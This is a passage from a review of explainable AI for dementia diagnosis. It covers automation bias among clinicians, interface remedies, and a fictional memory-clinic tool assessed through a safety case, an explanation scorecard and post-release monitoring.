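Less experienced clinicians often benefit most from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues that showed this pattern and no significant benefit for experts. Experts may benefit less because explanations point out things they would have seen anyway.

Novices are also easier to mislead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diseases in which lay people given explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice. But explanations don't always make lay people more credulous. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people reading radiology reports sometimes corrected a wrong answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction, apparently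 because the explanation gave them a reason to think again.

In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts. An expert can use the explanation to work out why a case is difficult, but a novice may not know which reasons to discount.

For dementia, this makes general practitioners, who see fewer cases than neurologists, the most important group to test. A trial that recruits only neurologists would provide little evidence of how much explanations help or mislead general practitioners.

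### Reader studies in dementia

Most studies of whether computer support helps doctors read dementia scans only compare readers with and without the support. *Impact of normative brain volume reports on the diagnosis of neurodegenerative dementia* examined reports that compare a patient's brain volumes with normal values. Two raters tried to identify Alzheimer's disease on MRI, and the researchers checked their answers against PET scans. With the reports, one rater's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.77 and the other's fell from 0.63 to 0.56. Neither change was statistically significant, and two raters are too few to show whether the reports help some kinds of reader more than others.

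The reports might help non-specialists in particular. *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe* explains that the usual visual rating scales depend on the reader's eye and experience, and that a lack of training seems to have kept many radiologists from using them. But a reader still has to judge whether a small hippocampus means Alzheimer's disease, and can't do that from its volume alone.

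Results for StateViewer, a tool from the Mayo Clinic, are more positive. It analyses FDG-PET scans, which show how much glucose different parts of the brain use, for patterns linked to nine types of dementia. Halsey (2025) reports a sensitivity of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.93 for the model itself. Mayo Clinic says the tool let clinicians read scans nearly twice as fast and with up to three times greater accuracy. The share of correct diagnoses could have tripled only if unaided clinicians were right at most a third of the time, so the claim may refer to the odds of a correct diagnosis.

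*The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports that clinicians using StateViewer were more accurate than either the clinicians or the program alone. StateViewer can suggest up to three diagnoses, and those suggestions may account for the whole improvement, so the comparison doesn't show what an explanation would add.

*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* presents the model that distinguishes ten types of dementia. On 100 cases, neurologists' assessments "augmented" by the model had an AUC 26.25% higher than the neurologists' assessments alone. The paper also uses Shapley values to describe which inputs influenced the model's output, but it compares neurologists' assessments with and without the model, so the gain can't be credited to those values. A gain of this kind also doesn't always show that doctors decided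 differently, because averaging a doctor's score with a model's can improve accuracy even if the doctor never sees the model's answer.

None of these dementia studies isolates the effect of an explanation, and none tests general practitioners or the diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. Al-bakri and colleagues showed doctors explanations for Alzheimer's predictions, but asked them about trust and did not test their decisions.

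The nearest evidence is a 2024 experiment on neurology decision support by Gombolay and colleagues, included in Jackson and colleagues' review. Explanations did not change performance or trust, and different kinds of explanation for individual predictions performed about equally well. Experts who found the AI more explainable performed worse. This is only one experiment, but it is a good reason not to choose a dementia tool's explanations based on which ones neurologists like.

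### Changing the interface

A tool can show how certain each prediction is, so that clinicians know when to be careful. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this. In one, showing the model's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the model was highly certain, possibly because they stopped checking. Displaying certainty would have been dangerous with the Parkinson's SPECT model that classified an abnormal scan as normal with almost complete confidence. The display takes little time to read, but developers have to check that the stated certainty matches how often the model is right.

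A stronger measure is to hide doubtful predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians treating simulated patients with respiratory failure. For conditions the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when shown the wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss.

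The message also made clinicians miss more conditions that needed treatment, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In a memory clinic, a similar effect could mean fewer amyloid tests for people who need them. The experiment also tested the method under favorable conditions, because the researchers knew the right answers and could hide every wrong prediction, whereas a real tool would have to estimate which predictions to hide.

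Many designers propose asking for the doctor's judgement first, so that the AI's recommendation can't anchor it. The evidence on whether this order is better is mixed. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. In the 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* notes that designs which force people to think before accepting advice can help, but make a system less pleasant or less easy to use.

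Presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis looks promising. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the two imaging studies with positive safety results both used designs intended to prevent over-reliance. One added friction, and the other gave contrasting explanations, like opposing sides in court. One of the two reported that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. For a patient with memory loss and hallucinations, a tool like this might present the evidence for Alzheimer's disease beside the evidence for Lewy body disease.

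A ranked list of diagnoses is not a substitute for an explanation. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, more than twice the rate for those who saw the plain output. The cases GPT-4 got wrong differed somewhat between formats, which may explain part of the gap. Developers have a reason to use ranked lists, because they may help a tool qualify for the US exemption from device regulation, but they should test whether the lists increase over-reliance.

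Teaching clinicians about AI has helped less than one might hope. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2026 study in which such teaching did not eliminate automation bias when doctors used a language model for diagnosis. In Jackson and colleagues' review, education did not change clinicians' trust, and knowing more about AI either had no effect on their decisions or made those decisions worse. Teaching neurologists the known weaknesses of a particular tool, with examples of its mistakes, might work better, but this would need to be tested in a separate trial.

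Most of these remedies take time, and few studies report how much. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors who used GPT-4 in a trial of treatment decisions scored higher but took longer. If a neurologist spends two extra minutes per patient recording her own diagnosis first, ten patients will take her 20 extra minutes. Giving clinicians less time may do harm, because time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions* seemed to make the effects of automation bias more severe, though it did not make the bias more frequent.

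The extra minutes may also preserve clinicians' diagnostic skill. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2025 study in which doctors who had routinely used AI during endoscopy became worse at detecting abnormalities without it. A neurologist who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer keeps practising diagnosis without help. The clinic can then compare her first answers, her final answers and any later amyloid results to see whether the tool makes her diagnoses more accurate.

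## A worked assessment of a memory-clinic tool

Suppose a specialist memory clinic is deciding whether to use a tool that flags probable Alzheimer's disease. The clinic, the tool and all figures are fictional. The tool combines two cognitive test scores, the volumes of the hippocampus and ventricles on MRI, and a blood test for p-tau217. Its model is a set of decision trees, and each result comes with a SHAP chart. If the tool flags a patient, the clinic orders an amyloid test, and only patients who test positive can get lecanemab or donanemab.

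The developer tested the tool at three other clinics, where it had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. An expert panel used amyloid scans and two years of follow-up to decide what mainly caused each person's symptoms, and the developer treated the panel's decisions as the correct answers. The panel did not see the p-tau217 results or the tool's output.

### What an explanation can do about 140 wrong flags

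The clinic receives 1,000 referrals a year, and Alzheimer's disease is the main cause of symptoms in 30% of them.

| | Alzheimer's is the main cause | Something else is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 255 | 140 | 395 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 560 | 605 |

So 35% of the flags are wrong. For the explanation to reduce errors, doctors who see it must be at least 1.8 times as likely to overrule a wrong flag as a right one, because there are 1.8 times as many right flags as wrong ones. Whether they can depends on why the flags are wrong.

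| Why the flag is wrong | People | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| An input is misleading, such as a memory score from someone who couldn't hear the questions | 45 | A chart that names the input, or an amyloid test |
| The inputs are accurate, but the person has another disease and no amyloid | 55 | An amyloid test |
| The person has amyloid, but another disease causes most of the symptoms | 40 | The neurologist's own examination |

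Even if doctors used the chart to catch all 45 errors in the top row and never overruled a correct flag, 95 of the remaining 350 flags (27%) would be wrong. A perfect amyloid test would remove 100 wrong flags and leave 295, of which 40 (14%) would be wrong. Since the clinic orders that test anyway, the chart's main possible benefit is avoiding up to 45 unnecessary tests.

The other 40 patients are in more danger, because their amyloid tests will be positive. A SHAP chart can't help them if the model has no information about hallucinations or movement. A fixed warning that the tool doesn't use either would be more useful.

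### The safety case

A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with one overall claim and divides it into narrower claims until each can be supported with evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build one for a machine-learning component. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages:

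1. Decide which safety requirements of the whole system apply to the component.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data kept apart from training.
6. Integrate the model into the working system and monitor it.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. A full case takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a car's pedestrian-braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

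AMLAS treats interpretability as a safety requirement only if the developer can link it to a safety outcome. "Doctors must find the chart clear" would not qualify, but "showing the chart must not make doctors accept more wrong flags" would. Hawkins and colleagues also want developers to consider automation bias when they rely on a person to catch the model's errors.

The clinic's overall claim is that using the tool to choose who gets an amyloid test will not cause more wrong treatment or missed diagnoses than current practice does.

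| Supporting claim | Evidence | Fictional result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate in clinics like this one | Tests at three independent clinics against the panel's conclusions | Met overall, but only 38 people in the tests had Lewy body disease |
| No input already contains the diagnosis | A record of who produced each input and what the panel saw | Met |
| The chart is stable and faithful to the model | The scorecard below | Partly met |
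| The chart does not make doctors accept more wrong flags | A randomised study of 40 doctors, with and without the chart | Met: they accepted 60% of wrong flags with the chart and 62% without it |
| A wrong flag cannot lead directly to treatment | The prescribing rule and an audit | Met for people without amyloid, but not for the 40 who have it |
| An unflagged patient still gets a full assessment | An audit of unflagged patients | Not yet known |
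| The clinic will notice if the tool gets worse | A monitoring plan | Written but untested |

In the doctors' study, the 95% confidence interval for the chart's effect on the share of wrong flags accepted ran from a decrease of 8 percentage points to an increase of 4. The clinic had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of up to 5 points. An increase of 5 points would mean seven more wrong flags accepted each year, most of which an amyloid test would correct. The study therefore supports the claim that the chart does little harm, but not that it helps doctors catch errors.

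The clinic now requires a neurologist to check every flagged patient for signs of Lewy body disease before making a diagnosis, because a better chart wouldn't close the gap in the prescribing claim.

How the panel reaches its answers also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease model whose error rate fell by 30%, with no change to the model, when three specialists settled the correct answers together instead of by majority vote.

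### The explanation scorecard

Lago and colleagues propose a card with two parts, one describing the explanation method and the other reporting tests of its stability, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. They designed the card for heatmaps but expect the four criteria to suit other explanations, including SHAP.

| Field | Entry for the fictional tool |
|---|---|
| Method | TreeSHAP, a post hoc method, with the software version recorded |
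| Context of use | Neurologists and geriatricians deciding whether to order an amyloid test |
| Limitations | Compares each patient with 500 other memory-clinic patients. Ignores hallucinations, movement and mood. Does not predict the effect of treatment. |
| Validation | 600 patients from three clinics, and a study of 40 doctors |
| Stability | The main reason stayed the same in 96% of patients tested twice within four weeks (limit: 95%). In 80% of flagged patients, at least eight of ten retrained models gave the same main reason (no limit set). |
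| Plausibility | Neurologists found the main reason consistent with Alzheimer's disease for 97% of right flags and 95% of wrong ones |
| Fidelity | Replacing the main input with a typical value changed the estimate more than replacing any other in 94% of patients (limit: 90%) |
| Usefulness | No reliable reduction in wrong flags accepted |

The chart combines the two cognitive scores into one input and the two MRI volumes into another, so the main reason shown for a flag is always cognition, MRI or the blood test. Because all three are established signs of Alzheimer's disease, the charts for wrong flags look almost as plausible as those for right ones. A developer who reported only the 97% could make the chart seem like a good safeguard.

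The choice of fidelity test matters too. *Explainability in action* defines score fidelity as 1 minus the difference between the model's probability and the probability reconstructed from the explanation. SHAP values add up to the prediction by design, so a SHAP chart could score almost perfectly even if it showed the wrong contributions for individual inputs. A test that replaces inputs is harder for it to pass.

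### What a clinician-informed checklist adds

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) has 14 items on an explanation's purpose, clinical value and reliability, and on what it reveals about the model. Clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. Other items cover confidence intervals from repeated training, agreement about whether an input raises or lowers each patient's estimate, and any evidence that the explanation captures causes.

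The most useful item for this clinic is the request that developers compare the main inputs behind correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose cognition is the main input behind 98 of the 140 wrong flags and 102 of the 255 right ones. Flags based mainly on cognition are then wrong 49% of the time, compared with 22% for the rest. The tool could show these error rates beside the chart, with advice for the doctor to check hearing, language and mood before relying on the score. Unlike the plausibility ratings, the error rates give her a reason to treat some flags differently from others.

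CLIX-M is weaker than the scorecard in two respects. Its "correctness" item compares explanations with a known right answer, such as the location of a lesion, which can measure plausibility instead of fidelity. Its actionability rating records whether clinicians think an explanation would help, whereas Lago and colleagues suggest testing users with and without the explanation.

Brankovic and colleagues also advise showing doctors mainly the inputs that are highly relevant and actionable. If a tool used age, which nobody can change, this could hide the main reason for a flag. A developer should shorten a chart by grouping inputs and keep any input that strongly affected the result.

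The checklist is provisional, and its developers plan to seek consensus among a wider group of experts. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* states that no validated instrument yet covers both an explanation's fidelity and its clinical relevance. For now, a team could use the scorecard for the tests and add CLIX-M's comparison of right and wrong predictions.

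### Withholding results when explanations disagree

As a further safeguard, the developer suggests having the tool run ten retrained models on each flagged patient and withhold the flag if fewer than eight produce the same main reason. According to the scorecard, the tool would withhold the flag for 79 of the 395 flagged patients (20%).

If disagreement were unrelated to errors, about 28 of the 79 withheld flags would be wrong, the same 35% as among all flags. The rule is informative only if more than 35% of the withheld flags are wrong.

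| | Withheld: wrong | Withheld: right | Shown: wrong | Shown: right | Share of shown flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule helps | 50 | 29 | 90 | 226 | 28% |
| The rule only delays diagnosis | 28 | 51 | 112 | 204 | 35% |

In the helpful case, doctors see 50 fewer wrong flags, but 29 people with Alzheimer's disease have to wait for a review. In the other case, 51 people with the disease have to wait, and the flags doctors see are no more reliable than before. If a review takes six weeks, those 51 people wait about 300 weeks in total.

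The rule could even make things worse. Poor recall, a small hippocampus and high p-tau217 are three strong reasons to flag a patient. Retrained models may rank those reasons differently but all classify her as probably having Alzheimer's disease. If many of the patients whose flags are withheld are like her, and only 20 of the 79 flags are wrong, the share of wrong flags among those shown rises to 38%. For such patients, the tool should still show the flag but hide the order of the reasons.

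Before adopting the rule, the developer should test it on patients whose correct diagnosis is known. With these numbers, 79 flags chosen at random would usually include between 21 and 35 wrong ones, so finding 32 would be little evidence that the rule works. The developer should also try withholding the 79 flags with estimates closest to the cutoff. If that catches as many errors as the rule does, the developer doesn't need to compare explanations.

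It also matters what the clinic does with patients for whom the tool withholds a prediction. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more conditions when the model deferred to them, so simply showing no prediction would be risky. Sending all 79 of these patients for an amyloid test would avoid the delay, but it would treat them exactly as if the tool had flagged them.

### Justifying a stability threshold

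There appears to be no accepted threshold for how stable an explanation must be. Lago and colleagues set none, and Brankovic and colleagues let cutoffs depend on the purpose. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, suggests reporting the correlation between SHAP rankings before and after small changes to the inputs, but gives no minimum acceptable value.

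A team can justify its threshold by starting from what doctors do with the explanation. At this clinic, a doctor repeats the memory test if the main reason for the flag is cognition and checks the scan if the main reason is MRI. If the main reason changes in 5% of patients when nothing relevant has changed, about 20 of the 395 patients flagged each year may get the wrong follow-up check. The clinic considers this tolerable because every flagged patient also has an amyloid test, so it set the limit at 95% agreement. A clinic without amyloid tests might reasonably require higher agreement.

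The team should choose the limit before seeing the results, write down the reasoning, and check that the charts differ between patients.

### The decision

Without the tool, the clinic would have to give amyloid tests to all 1,000 patients or rely on its doctors to choose. With the tool, it would give 395 tests but would miss 45 people with Alzheimer's disease unless doctors found them in other ways. The clinic therefore decides to run the tool for six months, recording its results without showing them to doctors. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment.

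If the tool misses no more patients than the clinic's doctors do and remains accurate, the clinic will use it to help choose who gets an amyloid test. Doctors may still order the test for any patient. The SHAP chart will be available on request, next to the warning about flags based mainly on cognition. The clinic will not adopt the withholding rule until the developer shows that the rule finds errors, and it does not count the chart as a safeguard in the safety case.

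### Checks after release

AMLAS requires developers to monitor the assumptions behind a model and to repeat the deployment stage after every update. It also calls for a log of erroneous inputs and outputs, including errors the developer predicts. For this tool, the first predicted error in the log should be Lewy body disease labelled as Alzheimer's.

Before an update, the clinic can run the old and new versions on the same 300 stored cases and compare both the flags and the main reasons. If accuracy is unchanged but many reasons differ, the clinic should warn its doctors. For a new scanner, the clinic needs a different check, such as scanning 20 volunteers on both machines and comparing their hippocampal volumes. The clinic can also use the charts to spot problems early. If MRI was the main reason for 30% of flags before the change and 45% after it, the clinic should suspect the scanner.

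Subgroup checks take time because each group has few patients. Suppose 42 people without Alzheimer's disease took the memory test in a second language, and the tool flagged 15 of them. Specificity in this group is 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 77%. The whole interval is below the promised 80%, so the clinic should stop relying on flags for this group while it investigates.

A log of the cases where doctors overruled the tool is useful only if the clinic also records the cases where they agreed with it, since accepting a wrong flag may do more harm than rejecting a right one. Each entry should contain the doctor's first opinion, the software version, the flag, the chart if the doctor opened it, the final decision and any later test result. The clinic should also offer amyloid tests to a random sample of unflagged patients. If it tests 60 of them, it can expect to find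 four or five of the people the tool missed, along with some who have amyloid but a different main disease.

The share of flags that are wrong is, by itself, a poor indicator of whether the model has deteriorated. If general practitioners begin referring more people with mild worries and prevalence falls to 15%, then 57% of flags will be wrong even though the model works as well as before. The clinic would then have to reconsider how it uses the tool, but retraining the model might not help.

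| What the clinic finds | Response |
|---|---|
| After an update, the chart fails the fidelity test but accuracy is unchanged | Withdraw the chart, keep the flag |
| Doctors accept more wrong flags when they open the chart | Withdraw the chart, keep the flag |
| A new scanner shifts hippocampal volumes enough to change flags | Withdraw both for patients scanned on it until the developer corrects the shift |
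| Sensitivity or specificity falls clearly below the agreed limit | Withdraw both |
| The model relies on a shortcut | Withdraw both, even if the chart reports the shortcut accurately |

Before the clinic withdraws the chart and keeps the rest of the tool, it should ask the developer whether the tool's legal status depends on the chart. It should also tell doctors why it removed the chart, since they may otherwise assume that the predictions have become less accurate.

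### A real model that is not ready

*A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* (Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates whether someone has dementia now or will have it by a chosen date up to ten years ahead. Its 20 inputs include the time horizon, age, test scores and whether the person can manage bills. The model finds the 100 most similar cases in its training data and counts how many had dementia. The researchers developed it on NACC data from 47,017 people and have put a research-only version online.

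The tool identified current dementia with a sensitivity of 0.951 and a specificity of 0.810, and 28% of its positive results were wrong. Its most influential input was how independently the person lives. Loss of independence is part of the definition of dementia, so some of this accuracy probably comes from restating the definition. Among people without dementia at the start, 63% of the tool's predictions of dementia within two years were wrong, mainly because only 9% of those with a known outcome developed it.

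The scores are also unsuitable as probabilities, because the average two-year score was 24%, more than twice the observed rate of 9%. Among people without dementia, men were 1.7 times as likely as women to get a false positive. Ez-zizi and colleagues say the model "should not be considered clinically ready".

The researchers plan to test the tool on past patients from a British memory clinic, recalibrate it if necessary, and then run it silently on new patients. They will then study whether clinicians can understand and act on its output, and how it affects referrals and workload. Reviews of clinical governance, cybersecurity and regulation would follow.

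The explanations need more work than this plan describes. The paper presents SHAP rankings and charts for two individuals, but its main text reports no test of their stability, fidelity or effect on decisions. The similar cases might be a more direct explanation, since the model bases its answer on them. But the researchers added synthetic dementia cases during training to balance the groups, so a doctor would need to know whether any of the "similar patients" were artificial.

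Ez-zizi and colleagues also suggest that clinicians could use the SHAP output to simulate how changing a risk factor might alter the outcome. The model gives higher risk scores to people who live with a partner, possibly because people who live alone tend to be more independent. A doctor would not advise a patient to live alone because of this association, but could easily assume that changing a patient's blood pressure or weight would alter the outcome as the model predicts. The planned usability study should test whether doctors make this mistake, and it should include patients for whom the model is wrong.
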